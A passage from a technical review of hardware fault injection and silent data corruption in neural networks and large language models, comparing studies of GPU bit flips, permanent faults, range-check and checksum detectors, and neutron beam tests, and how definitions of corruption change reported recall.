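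Counting alarms could also reveal a defective chip. If a defective chip gave a wrong answer on 1% of images and the monitor caught 90% of these errors, the monitor would raise about 970 genuine alarms an hour, compared with 11 false ones on a healthy chip. The defect would be noticeable within minutes unless unusual images were also setting off alarms.

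## Fault injection into large language models

An image classifier processes each image separately, so a soft error in an activation can spoil only one answer. A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and uses each token as input for the next, so one corrupted value can change all the text that follows. But it may change only the wording, and a differently worded answer can be just as good. Experimenters therefore have to decide which changes to the text count as harm before they can measure a detector's recall.

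### How one fault spreads through an answer

The model processes the whole prompt in one pass, called prefill. It stores intermediate results for each prompt token in a memory area called the KV cache, and calculates a score for every token it could write next. The token chosen from these scores begins the answer. In the decode stage, each further pass uses the newest token and the cache to produce one more token.

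A corrupted activation can affect later text in two ways. It can change a token. If the model writes "46" instead of "48" halfway through a calculation, it will probably continue with 46. Or the token stays the same, but corrupted values remain in the cache and every later pass uses them until the answer ends. A weight fault affects every pass anyway. (In training, a fault can also leave lasting changes in the model's parameters, as Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, report.)

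Chat systems often choose tokens partly at random, so two fault-free runs can produce different texts from the same prompt. Injection studies usually remove this randomness by always choosing the token with the highest score.

### Four definitions of SDC

Suppose the prompt is "Four boxes hold 12 pencils each. Ana takes 5. How many are left?" Without a fault, the model outputs "4 × 12 = 48 and 48 − 5 = 43. The answer is 43." The table shows how four definitions of silent data corruption (SDC) would classify some possible results of a fault.

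| Text after the fault | Any changed token | Wrong final answer | Lower task score | Visibly broken text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The boxes hold 48, and 48 − 5 = 43. The answer is 43." | SDC | Masked | Masked | Masked |
| "4 × 12 = 46 and 48 − 5 = 43. The answer is 43." | SDC | Masked | Masked | Masked |
| "4 × 12 = 46 and 46 − 5 = 41. The answer is 41." | SDC | SDC | SDC | Masked |
| "4 × 12 = 48 and 48 − 5 = 43. The answer is 43 43 43 43 …" | SDC | Depends on how the software extracts the answer | Same | SDC |

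*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts any changed token as an error. This measure is easy to automate, but it does not distinguish a harmless rewording from a wrong answer.

*FT2* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) counts an answer as silent data corruption (SDC) only if its meaning is wrong. If the fault-free text is "There are 5 people", then "The number of people is 5" counts as masked and "There are 4 people" counts as SDC. The paper tests only questions with definite answers, because software can't easily judge whether a reworded translation or summary is still correct.

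A task score is the model's result on a whole benchmark, such as its percentage of correct answers. On a single prompt, scoring the task is the same as checking the final answer, but over many prompts, gains and losses can cancel. If faults turn 30 of 1,000 answers from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only two percentage points, although 40 answers changed. Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) found in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* that faults in the computation considerably improved scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Across more than 13 million injections, performance fell by an average of 2.28%. They warn that such averages can make a model look resilient when the generated text has become much worse.

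### Bit flips in GPU instructions

Chai and colleagues ran two versions each of GPT2, Llama3.2 and Qwen3, with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters, on an NVIDIA A100 GPU. They extended the instruction-level injector NVBitFI to inject several faults per run, target a chosen instruction type or bit, and link each fault to a layer of the model. Each fault flips one bit in a register that an instruction is about to read. The main experiments used 3,000 to 5,000 runs per model, plus 500 for each instruction type and bit position.

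A single flip caused SDC or a detected unrecoverable error (DUE) in 21.7% of runs on average, and eight flips did so in 85.6%. Eight independent flips, each with a 21.7% chance of causing SDC or DUE, would do so in 1 − 0.783^8, or 86%, of runs, so the faults seem to act almost independently.

Most of these failures were DUEs, typically because a flip corrupted a memory address or register reference. The 3,000 single-fault runs on each model produced 200 SDCs, or about 1.1% of runs if that total covers all six models. Of these SDCs, 89% came from wrong numbers, such as a value that a flip changed from about 0.2 to 6.8 × 10^37. The other 11% came from wrong addresses, as when the GPU writes a correct number to the wrong place. A range check could easily miss that kind of fault.

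Flipping bit 30, the top exponent bit of a 32-bit floating-point number, did the most harm. It caused SDC in about 24% of runs on GPT2 and Llama3.2, while flips in bits 0 to 28 rarely caused it in more than 1%. The campaign tested only every fourth bit up to 28, plus bits 30 and 31. It therefore didn't test bit 14, which is the top exponent bit of the lower number when a GPU register holds two 16-bit numbers.

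Chai and colleagues compared parts of the model by measuring how often a fault that corrupted a part's output also made the final output wrong. The most vulnerable part was the last layer, which turns activations into token scores. In the smaller Qwen3 model, more than 18% of errors there changed the final output, compared with roughly 3–6% in the attention and feed-forward layers and generally below 2% in normalisation layers.

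Some of the earliest layers were also vulnerable. In the larger Llama3.2 model, the error rate was close to 30% in the first layer and much lower in the middle and later ones. These figures are rough because the 5,000 runs were spread over 28 layers, an average of fewer than 180 per layer.

The comparison of tasks used a different measure, the share of runs that still gave a correct result. With eight faults, some models still solved a school mathematics problem about 60% of the time, while GPT2's share of correct runs on the text-prediction test WikiText-2 fell from 68.6% to below 10%. However, each model ran on single examples from the datasets, because one summarisation passage takes trillions of instructions. The differences may therefore come from the chosen examples as much as from the tasks.

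### Faults at different stages and layers

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, injected faults at tensor level into the larger models Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek-7B and Gemma-7B, which have 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters. Their injector, LLMFI, uses PyTorch hooks to flip one bit in an activation or a weight. It also separates two steps that normally happen together, filling the cache in one pass over the prompt and producing the first token of the answer in another pass over the last prompt token. The experimenter can therefore corrupt the first token without damaging the cached prompt.

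They tested 13 tasks in reasoning, multilingual understanding, mathematics and programming, with three models, three stages and two fault types, for a total of 234 combinations. For each combination, they injected ten faults per test question, one at a time, and measured accuracy.

Without faults, Phi answered 84.0% of BoolQ's yes-or-no questions correctly. Activation faults reduced this to 79.4% when they occurred during the first-token pass and to 82.7% when they occurred during prefill. Faults in the decode stage had no effect because the first token already contains the answer.

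In programming tasks, where the whole text matters, weight faults did more damage than activation faults in prefill because they persist. On HumanEval, the models' average accuracy fell from 42.4% to 40.2% with activation faults in prefill and to 38.2% with weight faults. In mathematics and programming, faults early in the decode stage were harder to recover from than later ones. For one mathematics problem, faults did little harm at nearly all the steps tested, but at two of them accuracy dropped by up to 10%. Huang and colleagues suspect that such steps produce important tokens, such as the numbers in a calculation.

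The models used 16-bit floating point, in which bit 14 is the top exponent bit. Flipping it turns 0.5 into 32,768. On BoolQ, these flips reduced Phi's accuracy to 62.8%, while flips of other bits left it between 80.5% and 92.9%. (The upper figure is well above the fault-free accuracy, so it may be a misprint.)

The last three or four blocks of layers were the most vulnerable. This seems to contradict the results for Llama3.2, but the two studies measured different things. Huang and colleagues injected these faults only during the first-token pass and checked only the answer to a reasoning question. An early error that only rewords a longer text would count under the any-token definition but not under theirs. The difference between blocks was also small. With Phi on the science test ARC, accuracy was 81.3–82.2% for faults in the first 29 blocks and 80.2–80.4% for faults in the last three.

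Within the last block, faults did the most damage in the "down projection", the layer that compresses a long list of activations into a shorter one. They lowered Phi's accuracy on BoolQ to 76.8%. The layer that expands the list was the most resilient. Huang and colleagues conclude that expansion dilutes an error and compression concentrates it.

### ReaLM: a checksum that ignores tolerable errors

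An ordinary checksum scheme repeats a matrix multiplication whenever the product has the wrong column sums. *ReaLM* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) repeats fewer multiplications by ignoring errors that the model can tolerate. It is designed for an accelerator that saves energy by running at low voltage, where timing errors are common.

Xie and colleagues flipped bits in the 32-bit integer results of matrix products in OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-2-7B to find out which errors matter. Most parts of the models tolerated a few huge errors or many small ones, but not a moderate number of medium-sized errors. In the down projection and the output layer of the attention block, however, even a few large errors did serious damage. They attribute this sensitivity to the normalisation step that follows, which rescales all the activations according to their overall spread, so one enormous value distorts the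 rest.

For each matrix product, the circuit does the following:

1. It calculates the difference between the actual and expected sum of every column.
2. It adds up the differences and uses the total to set a size threshold. The larger the total, the lower the threshold.
3. It counts the columns whose difference exceeds the threshold.
4. If the count exceeds a second limit, the accelerator repeats the multiplication at normal voltage.

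Suppose the size threshold is 1,000 and the limit is three columns. The circuit ignores one column that is wrong by a million, or 200 columns that are each wrong by 10. It requests a repeat if 20 columns are each wrong by 5,000.

In the main test, the circuit protected one type of layer in OPT-1.3B, with the voltage reduced from 0.9 to 0.72 volts. The test measured perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token in an existing text. A perplexity of 15 corresponds to a choice among 15 equally likely tokens. Faults raised perplexity by 18.54 without protection and by 0.29 with ReaLM. The circuit added 1.42% to the chip area and 1.79% to the power.

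Xie and colleagues set the thresholds to allow a rise of 0.3, so a result of 0.29 mainly shows that the tuning worked. They don't report what share of harmful faults the circuit flagged. They leave out memory faults, because error-correcting codes can handle them, and permanent faults, which they consider fairly easy to detect. However, defective GPUs at ByteDance passed general stress tests, which suggests that permanent faults can be hard to detect. ReaLM also doesn't cover most of the decode stage when a model answers one user at a time, because accelerators typically do that work in separate vector units.

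### FT2: bounds from the first token

Recording the bounds for a range check on a language model took up to 217.5 hours on an A100 GPU. Using bounds from another dataset instead can make correct answers wrong even without a fault. This happened to 1.09–1.81% of correct answers when Sun and colleagues tried it while developing FT2.

FT2 sets new activation bounds for every answer. It records the highest and lowest activation in each protected layer while the model generates the first token, then doubles this range. From the second token on, it resets any activation outside the range to the nearest bound. It also replaces undefined values with zero throughout generation. Some widening is necessary because, in one test, the unwidened bounds clipped so many normal values that they caused more wrong answers than they prevented.

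To save time, FT2 protects a layer only if its output reaches the next matrix multiplication without passing through an activation function or a scaling step, either of which could shrink a huge value. The down projection meets this condition, so FT2 is one of three studies that identify it as critical, each with a different explanation.

Sun and colleagues tested FT2 on seven models. They used 50 questions per dataset that all the models answered correctly without faults, and injected 500 faults per question. Each fault flipped one bit anywhere in an activation, two bits, or one bit in the exponent. On average, FT2 reduced the share of wrong answers by 92.92%, to 0.25%, and increased the running time by 3.42%. The share of wrong answers was higher with their reimplementations of Ranger (2.83%) and Global Clipper (2.61%), because both methods leave important layers unprotected.

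There are no bounds while the model generates the first token. Sun and colleagues consider this acceptable because generating the first token took less than 9% of the running time, and the token is often an unimportant word such as "the". This argument doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, where the first token can be the whole answer.

The campaign tested only transient faults, but permanent faults could be a bigger problem for FT2. A permanent fault may produce huge values while the model generates the first token. FT2 would then include those values in its bounds and accept similar errors for the rest of the answer.

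### Generating the first token twice

One of the 2026 proposals by Huang and colleagues protects the part of inference that FT2 leaves unprotected. After prefill, the model generates the first token a second time from the same cache. If the two tokens differ, the system discards the inference and starts again. This check detected 82.20% of the activation faults that lowered accuracy, and it made the first token take 3.37% longer. Most misses occurred when a fault had corrupted the cache, because both attempts then used the same wrong data. The detection rate covers only faults during prefill and first-token generation, since the check can't detect later ones.

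Huang and colleagues also tried checksums on only the most sensitive layers, including the down projection. These checksums covered about 31% of the matrix arithmetic and prevented between 80% and 90% of the accuracy loss, depending on the model and task. They estimated the overhead from the number of operations rather than measuring the running time.

A third proposal, using 8-bit integers in the down projection, shows why fault-free runs matter. On BoolQ, it raised Phi's accuracy with a fault from 79.35% to 81.74%, but lowered its accuracy without a fault from 84.00% to 82.93%. The change would raise average accuracy only if a fault occurred in more than about 31% of inferences.

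### How the definition changes recall

Suppose an experimenter injects 10,000 faults into a model, and 200 of them change the text. These invented counts show how many of the 200 a detector flags:

| Effect on the text | Faults | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Different wording, correct answer | 140 | 30 |
| Normal-looking text, wrong answer | 40 | 24 |
| Broken text, wrong answer | 20 | 20 |

If any changed token counts as SDC, recall is 74/200, or 37%. If only wrong answers count, it is 44/60, or 73%. If only broken text counts, it is 20/20, or 100%. The detector and its alarms are the same in all three cases, but the SDC count falls from 200 to 20.

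Precision moves the other way. If the detector also raises 26 alarms for faults that leave the text unchanged, it raises 100 in total, and its precision is 74%, 44% or 20%, depending on which outcomes count as failures. A paper that counts only broken text could report perfect recall even though the detector missed 16 wrong answers that look normal. Users are probably least likely to notice these errors.

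The published figures differ in what they measure as well as in how they define SDC. FT2 corrects faults, as Ranger does, so its 92.92% is a reduction in wrong answers rather than recall. The 82.20% for generating the first token twice is closer to ordinary recall, but it covers only faults in the early part of an inference. Calculating a reduction from ReaLM's perplexity figures in the same way as FT2 would give 98.4%, which does not measure the share of faults detected.

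Even the SDC rates without protection are hard to compare. Chai and colleagues counted any changed token as SDC and found it in only about 1.1% of runs, while the FT2 study counted only wrong answers and found rates of 0.92–3.03% for single flips. The broader definition should give a higher rate, so the injection level probably explains much of the discrepancy. The FT2 experiments flipped bits in finished 16-bit activations, where one flip in 16 hits the top exponent bit. In Chai and colleagues' GPU study, many flips hit addresses instead and stopped the program.

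To compare two detectors fairly, researchers would need to use the same model, the same prompts and a stored list of faults, as in PyTorchALFI. If they also saved the full text and alarms from every run, others could recalculate recall under their own definition of SDC.

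## What changes when faults are injected nearer the hardware

The injection level affects the share of faults that do harm, and it can also change which protection method looks best. In *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening*, Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2024) tested three software methods with tensor-level and instruction-level faults, and concluded that permanent faults at the instruction level completely change the ranking of the methods. All three methods correct faults instead of reporting them, so the study measures accuracy and wrong answers, not recall. But the methods all work by limiting activations, so, like a range check, they rely on harmful faults producing large values.

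### Three protection methods at two levels

The methods were Ranger, Swap ReLU6 and Adaptive Clipper. Swap ReLU6 uses an activation function whose output never exceeds 6. Adaptive Clipper bounds the activation functions and fine-tunes the weights. Researchers at the Polytechnic University of Turin applied each method to LeNet5, which recognizes handwritten digits, and to MobileNetV2 and ResNet18, which sort small photographs into ten classes.

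The tensor-level experiments used a modified PyTorchFI to flip bits in weights and activations. The instruction-level experiments used a modified NVBitFI to simulate stuck-at faults in a GPU, 10,496 in registers and 1,536 in the inputs and outputs of arithmetic units.

Single-bit flips in weights changed the predicted class in at most 10% of cases, and stuck-at faults did so in up to 31%. Faults in registers also crashed or hung the program in up to 47.5% of cases, which never happened when faults were injected at tensor level.

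A stuck-at fault can corrupt a value every time the program uses the faulty part, so it does more damage than one flipped bit. To make the comparison fairer, Esposito and colleagues counted how often each stuck-at fault changed a bit and divided that count by the number of times the program used the register. They then flipped bits in tensors at similar rates. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, for error rates between one in a million and one in 100,000.

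| | Bit flips in weights | Bit flips in activations | Stuck-at faults in arithmetic units |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, unprotected | 66.6 | 67.4 | 34.3 |
| with Ranger | 69.4 | 68.1 | 68.5 |
| with Swap ReLU6 | 81.6 | 58.7 | 60.6 |
| with Adaptive Clipper | 72.5 | 51.3 | 49.1 |
| ResNet18, unprotected | 30.7 | 74.0 | 67.3 |
| with Ranger | 43.9 | 80.4 | 42.5 |
| with Swap ReLU6 | 30.6 | 71.0 | 71.7 |
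| with Adaptive Clipper | 41.3 | 76.0 | 50.4 |
| LeNet5, unprotected | 75.5 | 75.1 | 86.2 |
| with Ranger | 93.5 | 93.6 | 91.4 |
| with Swap ReLU6 | 76.4 | 88.1 | 90.5 |
| with Adaptive Clipper | 95.0 | 94.0 | 91.6 |

On ResNet18, the order of the methods reverses between tensor-level and stuck-at faults. Ranger does best with both kinds of tensor-level fault but worst with stuck-at faults, where its accuracy is nearly 25 points below that of the unprotected network. On LeNet5, the order is the same for all three kinds of fault. On MobileNetV2, flips in activations give the same order as stuck-at faults, but flips in weights give a different one.

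"Completely" is therefore too strong as a general description. Even on ResNet18, the reversal disappears when the stuck-at faults cause errors less often than once in a million uses. Swap ReLU6 was also more accurate with the more frequent errors (71.7%) than with the rarer ones (65.9%), which suggests that few faults fell into the more frequent group. Swap ReLU6 also reduces ResNet18's fault-free accuracy from 88.1% to 72.8%, a large loss in normal use in return for protection against a rare event.

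The paper is also inconsistent about MobileNetV2. In its results section, Swap ReLU6 is the best method at tensor level and ineffective at instruction level, but in its conclusion, Swap ReLU6 is the best at instruction level. With Adaptive Clipper, MobileNetV2's fault-free accuracy is 76.40% in the tensor-level results and 84.13% in the instruction-level results. The injection level can't affect a run without faults, and 84.13% is also the figure for ResNet18, so it may have been copied by mistake. The study is reasonable evidence that the ranking of methods can depend on the injection level, but weak evidence about which method is best.

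### Permanent faults in a GPU

A larger study from Turin helps explain why limiting activations can fail. In *Effective Fault Effects Evaluation for Permanent Faults in GPUs executing DNNs*, Guerrero-Balaguera, Rodriguez Condia and Sonza Reorda (2025) injected more than 160,000 permanent faults into a GPU running ten networks. To simulate a faulty register, their tool adds a short routine after every instruction that writes to it. The routine forces one bit to its stuck value, so the fault lasts for the whole inference. To simulate a faulty arithmetic unit, the tool corrupts the inputs or outputs of every instruction of the chosen type that runs on that unit.

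The effects depended strongly on the faulty part:

| Faulty part | Crash or hang | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| General registers | 32–55% of faults | Under 10% for five networks, almost 20% for two |
| Predicate registers, which decide which branch of a program a thread follows | Over 60%, except about 20% for LeNet | Up to about 5% |
| Integer units | Over 40% | About 15% |
| Special function units, for operations such as square roots | Up to about 40% | 20–50% |
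| 32-bit floating-point units | None | 10–40% |
| Tensor cores, which multiply small matrices | None | From under 20% to about 80% |

In their summary, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues say that up to 64% of the GPU hardware faults had critical effects, but they also report about 80% for tensor-core faults in one object detector. When they injected stuck-at faults into the networks' weights, fewer than 10% had critical effects. The hardware percentages may be somewhat higher than average because the team injected those faults into the GPU's busiest processor. For classifiers, a fault counted as critical if it changed even one answer among 1,000 images, so these percentages don't show how often a defective GPU gives a wrong answer.

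Integer units do little of a network's arithmetic, but they calculate memory addresses and thread numbers. A GPU divides a layer among many threads, and each thread uses its number to work out which data to read and where to write the result. If a fault changes a high bit of an address, the address usually falls outside the permitted memory and the program crashes. If it changes a low bit, the address is often still valid but points to the wrong data.

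Suppose thread 36 should calculate output 36, but the lowest bit of its thread number is stuck at 1. The thread then uses the number 37, so output 37 is calculated twice and output 36 is never calculated. Every number in this calculation has an ordinary size. Faults in registers R3 to R11, which typically hold thread and block numbers, reduced accuracy by more than half on average.

Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues conclude that clipping activations can't deal with faults of this kind. Clipping happens after the GPU has finished one or more operations, so it can shrink an enormous value but can't recover an output that no thread calculated. Clipping also gives the GPU more work, which can make the network more sensitive to faults. This could be one reason Ranger made ResNet18 worse, though Esposito and colleagues didn't isolate the cause.

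The 2025 study suggests protecting the GPU's own programs instead. A program could calculate each thread number a second time with a different kind of operation, or run every thread twice on different cores. Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues leave testing these ideas to future work.

They also ran single layers on two GPUs and found that the same kind of fault left different patterns. In LeNet's first layer, a faulty multiply-add unit corrupted compact regions of the output on a desktop GPU, but scattered positions on a small embedded one. An error pattern from one GPU may therefore be wrong for another.

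An instruction-level tool can't inject faults into the scheduler, which assigns work to the threads. Guerrero-Balaguera, Rodriguez Condia and colleagues (2023) therefore simulated a GPU's scheduler and controllers at gate level in *Understanding the Effects of Permanent Faults in GPU's Parallelism Management and Control*. They examined about 583,000 fault effects and reproduced the resulting errors in 13 applications and two neural networks. The faults could replace an instruction with another, change the addresses it used, or change a thread's status.

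### Soft errors in a systolic array

Soft errors can look less harmful when injected nearer the hardware, because the circuits mask some of them. This is why Tonetto and colleagues found that flipping bits in software overestimated the errors' effect by an average factor of 5.3 across ten image classifiers.

That average can't serve as a correction factor because the ratio varied so much between networks. It was about 1.6 for GoogLeNet and about 11 for the small transformer DeiT-Tiny. Measured with software flips, DeiT-Tiny is about ten times as vulnerable as ResNet-50, but in the simulated hardware it is less than three times as vulnerable.

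In *Single-Event Upset Analysis of a Systolic Array based Deep Neural Network Accelerator*, Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2024) show where some of the masking happens. They simulated systolic arrays of three sizes at register-transfer level, along with the circuits that round the 32-bit sums to 8 bits and apply ReLU. Over 10 million iterations, they flipped one register bit at a time while the array processed random numbers with a distribution typical of neural networks.

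A flip in a 32-bit sum could disappear when the circuit discarded the lowest bits, or when ReLU turned a negative result into zero. If it survived, it produced larger errors than a flip in any other group of registers. The registers holding these sums also made up most of the array's storage cells, so Jonckers and colleagues recommend protecting them first. A flip in a register that passes activations along the array could spread to several columns, and at least one error was more likely to survive ReLU in a larger array.

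Only the registers that hold the final 8-bit results had no masking, because nothing happens to a value after that point. A tensor-level tool that flips a bit in a finished activation imitates a fault in these registers, which probably accounts for part of the overestimate that Tonetto and colleagues measured.

The eight groups of registers in this study belong to the data path, so the results don't cover control faults. *Thales* reports that control accounts for 17% of the storage cells in its 32 × 32 systolic array, the same share as in the NVDLA accelerator.

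Tonetto and colleagues simulated two control faults: a skipped multiplication and a running sum taken from the unit above. Neither fault creates an enormous number by itself, so a range check would probably miss many of the resulting errors, though they did not test a detector.

### NVIDIA's gate-level campaign

In May 2026, Tung and colleagues published results from a campaign at the lowest of these levels. They simulated stuck-at faults in the gates of an unnamed NVIDIA data-centre GPU. They modelled only two of its streaming multiprocessors, the processor blocks that make up a GPU, but the campaign still took more than three million simulator hours.

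The GPU ran 63 small programs instead of neural networks. Each program performed one kind of operation, such as an addition or a matrix multiplication, in one number format.

Many faults can't affect a particular program because its inputs never activate them. A preliminary check removed these faults, reducing the list for one representative program from 6,925 to 1,507, so the campaign doesn't show what share of all stuck-at faults would corrupt a result. In the remaining runs, about 25,000 faults caused silent data corruption (SDC), and about 28,000 caused a hang or a detected unrecoverable error (DUE).

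The 25,000 SDC cases contained about 600 million corrupted values:

| Corrupted value | Share |
|---|---|
| Zero | 50.68% |
| Another valid-looking number | 48.31% |
| Positive or negative infinity | 0.62% |
| Not a number (NaN) | 0.39% |

Most of the zeros came from faults in control circuits. If such a fault stops a thread from calculating or storing its result, the output memory keeps its previous content. The test programs started with zeros in that memory, so the missing results appeared as zeros. A single control fault often corrupted between 20% and 75% of one multiprocessor's output.

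A fault in an arithmetic unit usually corrupted fewer values and was more likely to leave a wrong nonzero number than a zero. These units take up most of the chip's area, so they contain most of the possible faults. Faults in the tensor cores were the most likely to produce infinities and NaNs.

When a fault changed a number without producing one of these special values, it usually changed more than one bit. Single-bit flips made up less than 40% of such cases. The lowest bits changed most often and the exponent bits least often, which Tung and colleagues attribute to the simpler design of the exponent circuits. The 2021 safety argument used a very different fault model, in which each fault flipped one bit and flips of the top exponent bit caused nearly all the SDC from weight faults.

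The corrupted positions also followed regular patterns. GPUs run threads in groups of 32, and several threads in a group can share a circuit. If a faulty circuit serves every 16th thread, for example, it might corrupt outputs 3, 19, 35, 51 and so on. Tung and colleagues found repeating intervals of 2, 4, 8 and 16, depending on the faulty part and the number format.

### What these errors mean for a range check

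The campaign tested no detector, so its consequences for range checks are an inference from the corrupted values.

After a ReLU layer, the lowest normal activation is zero, so a range check with a lower bound of zero accepts every zeroed activation. Layers without ReLU usually produce both positive and negative numbers, so zero lies within their bounds too.

An error in the mantissa will usually pass the check as well. However many mantissa bits a fault flips, the number stays between the same two powers of two. An activation of 20 can become any number from 16 to just under 32, and if the upper bound is 45, the check accepts all of these values. Only an activation already fairly close to the bound can cross it this way.

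So a range check accepts the most common corrupted value in the campaign almost everywhere, and it probably accepts many of the other valid-looking numbers too. The check would detect an infinity, and a simple additional test detects NaN, but infinities and NaNs together made up only 1.01% of the corrupted values.

An error that passes the range check is a missed SDC only if it changes the network's answer. ReLU produces many zeros even without faults, and Clipper sets suspicious activations to zero, after which few wrong answers remained in the 2021 tests. A fault that zeroes a handful of activations may well leave the answer unchanged, and so count as masked, but one that zeroes half a layer is much more likely to change it.

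A check in a later layer can also catch an error that the check in an earlier layer missed. Suppose the fault-free sum is 30 − 25 = 5, and a fault zeroes the activation that contributes the −25. The sum becomes 30, and if the upper bound in that layer is 20, the check raises an alarm.

### Why 1% is not the recall

These shares are percentages of corrupted values, so they don't give a range check's recall, which is the share of faults it catches. A range check flags a fault if even one value is outside the bounds, and an average SDC case in the campaign contained about 24,000 corrupted values, so the check may catch more than about 1% of faults.

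A few faults can also account for most of the corrupted values. The largest output memory held 64 megabytes, or about 16 million 32-bit numbers, so a fault that corrupts half of them adds 8 million corrupted values to the total. 75 such faults would account for all 600 million corrupted values, although the campaign recorded about 25,000 SDC cases.

Two invented examples show how far the two measures can diverge. Each has ten harmful faults:

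| | One large fault | Nine small faults | Corrupted values out of bounds | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | Sets 900,000 values to zero | Each corrupts 1,000 values and makes one of them enormous | 0.001% | 90% |
| Example B | Makes 900,000 values enormous | Each makes 1,000 values slightly wrong | 99% | 10% |

The check flags nine of the ten faults in example A, even though nearly all the corrupted values pass it. In example B, it misses nine of the ten faults, even though almost every corrupted value is out of bounds. NVIDIA's percentages are compatible with either high or low recall.

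A recall figure would require further steps:

1. Take the errors that each fault caused, separately for every fault.
2. Insert them into the layers of a real network and let the inference finish.
3. Select the faults that change the answer, and count how many of them the range check flagged.

To obtain diagnostic coverage, the experimenter would also have to weight each fault by how often it occurs in real chips.

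In the test programs, a missing result appears as a zero because the memory started at zero. When a GPU runs a network, however, that memory may still contain results from an earlier layer or image, so a thread that fails to write its output would leave an old activation in place. If that activation came from the same layer, its magnitude would be normal and a range check would probably accept it. If it came from a layer with much larger activations, the check might catch it. An experiment would therefore have to reproduce how the software reuses memory, or at least test both cases.

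The campaign also covers only permanent faults. In 2021, Geissler and colleagues measured a recall of 98.9–100% for simulated soft errors in weights and activations. The new percentages don't contradict that result, but they make it unsafe to assume the same recall for defective GPUs.

The stuck-at model is also a simplification. Tung and colleagues argue that errors from most local defects, including touching wires and slow signals, travel along the same paths through the circuit. They therefore expect similar patterns, though some defects may corrupt more values. This is plausible, but the campaign didn't test it. The campaign also covered only one GPU architecture, and the difference between the two GPUs in the Turin study suggests that the patterns may not apply to other architectures.

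### Injecting the measured patterns

Simulating a whole network at gate level would take far too long. Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues estimate that even at register-transfer level, simulating 1,000 faults in a GPU running the tiny network LeNet would take more than 10,000 days. Tung and colleagues propose to inject the measured errors in software instead:

1. The experimenter chooses an error profile that matches the operation and the number format. The profile can describe one particular fault or the average for one hardware unit.
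2. The tool treats the layer's output as a long list and divides it into blocks that match the measured intervals.
3. Within each block, it corrupts values at the positions where the simulated faults tended to cause errors.
4. For each of these values, it draws one of the measured outcomes: a zero, an infinity, NaN or a bit flip.
5. For a bit flip, it draws which bits change, and how many, from the measured distributions.

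If an experimenter ignored the profiles and drew every corrupted value from the overall percentages, a simulated fault with 24,000 corrupted values would contain about 240 infinities and NaNs. Nearly every large fault would contain at least one, so a simple test for these values would appear to catch almost everything. In a real GPU, a control fault may produce only zeros, which the test would miss. Profiles for single faults avoid this problem. Averages for a hardware unit reduce it but still mix the errors of different faults.

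Rodriguez Condia, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues used a similar method earlier, in *A Multi-level approach to evaluate the impact of GPU Permanent Faults* (2022). They simulated faults in a GPU's integer and floating-point units at gate level, recorded the resulting errors in tables, and reproduced those errors in software while a network was running. The evaluation took about 1,180 hours for one very small network. NVIDIA's proposal should be much faster once the profiles exist, because the tool only has to rewrite a layer's output.

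Tung and colleagues present the method as a template and don't use it to re-test a detector. The 2017 and 2021 recall figures for range checks predate these patterns and come from tests with single bit flips. An experimenter could re-test the old detectors by running them all on one saved list of simulated faults, then on ordinary bit flips with the same images for comparison. The experimenter should keep the results for control faults and arithmetic faults separate, because a range check could do well on one group and miss nearly all of the other.

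## Radiation beams and data-centre records as checks on simulated faults

In nearly all the campaigns described so far, an experimenter chose the faults. Beam tests, which expose a running chip to neutrons, and data-centre records of chips that developed defects both include faults that nobody chose, so they can show whether simulated faults resemble real ones. Neither is enough on its own to measure a detector's recall, because beam tests produce few harmful errors and data-centre records leave out errors that nobody noticed.

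### Neural networks in a neutron beam

At sea level, about 13 neutrons an hour pass through each square centimetre of a chip, far too few to study soft errors in a single GPU. In *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022) exposed NVIDIA's K40 and V100 GPUs to about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second. They used beams at ChipIR in the UK and LANSCE in the United States, where the neutrons have a range of energies similar to that of natural ones. An hour in such a beam delivers about as many neutrons as 110,000 years at sea level.

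The K40 ran two object detectors (YOLOv1 and Faster R-CNN) and a classifier (ResNet), and the V100 ran YOLOv3. Each network spent at least 24 hours in the beam. Fewer than one run in 1,000 went wrong, so two neutrons rarely affected the same run. A watchdog program restarted the network if it hung, and a remote switch restarted the computer if it stopped responding.

To get a failure rate from such a test, the experimenter divides the errors by the number of neutrons per square centimetre and multiplies by the natural rate. If a network produced 100 errors in 24 hours (an invented count), the rate would be

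100 / (3.5 × 10^6 × 86,400) × 13 × 10^9 ≈ 4.3 FIT.

The paper gives only relative rates, to protect business-sensitive information. Crashes and hangs were more common than silent data corruption (SDC) in every configuration. Rech, a co-author, reports the same pattern in slides on earlier GPU tests.

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues call an SDC critical if it changes the classification or the detected objects, and tolerable if it changes only the raw output. Turning on the K40's error-correcting codes reduced the SDC rate by only 14–22%, and raised the critical share of SDCs from 8% to 61% for YOLOv1 and from 5% to 25% for Faster R-CNN. The paper's explanation is that the codes correct memory errors, many of which the network would tolerate anyway, but don't protect the arithmetic and control circuits.

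That explains a larger critical share, but the figures also imply a higher rate of critical errors. For YOLOv1, the total error rate fell by 21% while the critical share rose from 8% to 61%, so the rate of critical errors would have risen about sixfold. Error-correcting codes are unlikely to cause six times as many wrong detections. The shares may come from very few events, but the paper doesn't give the counts.

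### Blocks of wrong values

The team also tested matrix multiplication separately, since it accounts for 70–86% of these networks' operations. Most SDCs corrupted more than one element of the product, although each SDC came from a single neutron. Some corrupted a row or column, and others a rectangular block. A fault that disrupts the scheduling of the GPU's threads can corrupt a whole block, because a group of threads calculates each block of the product.

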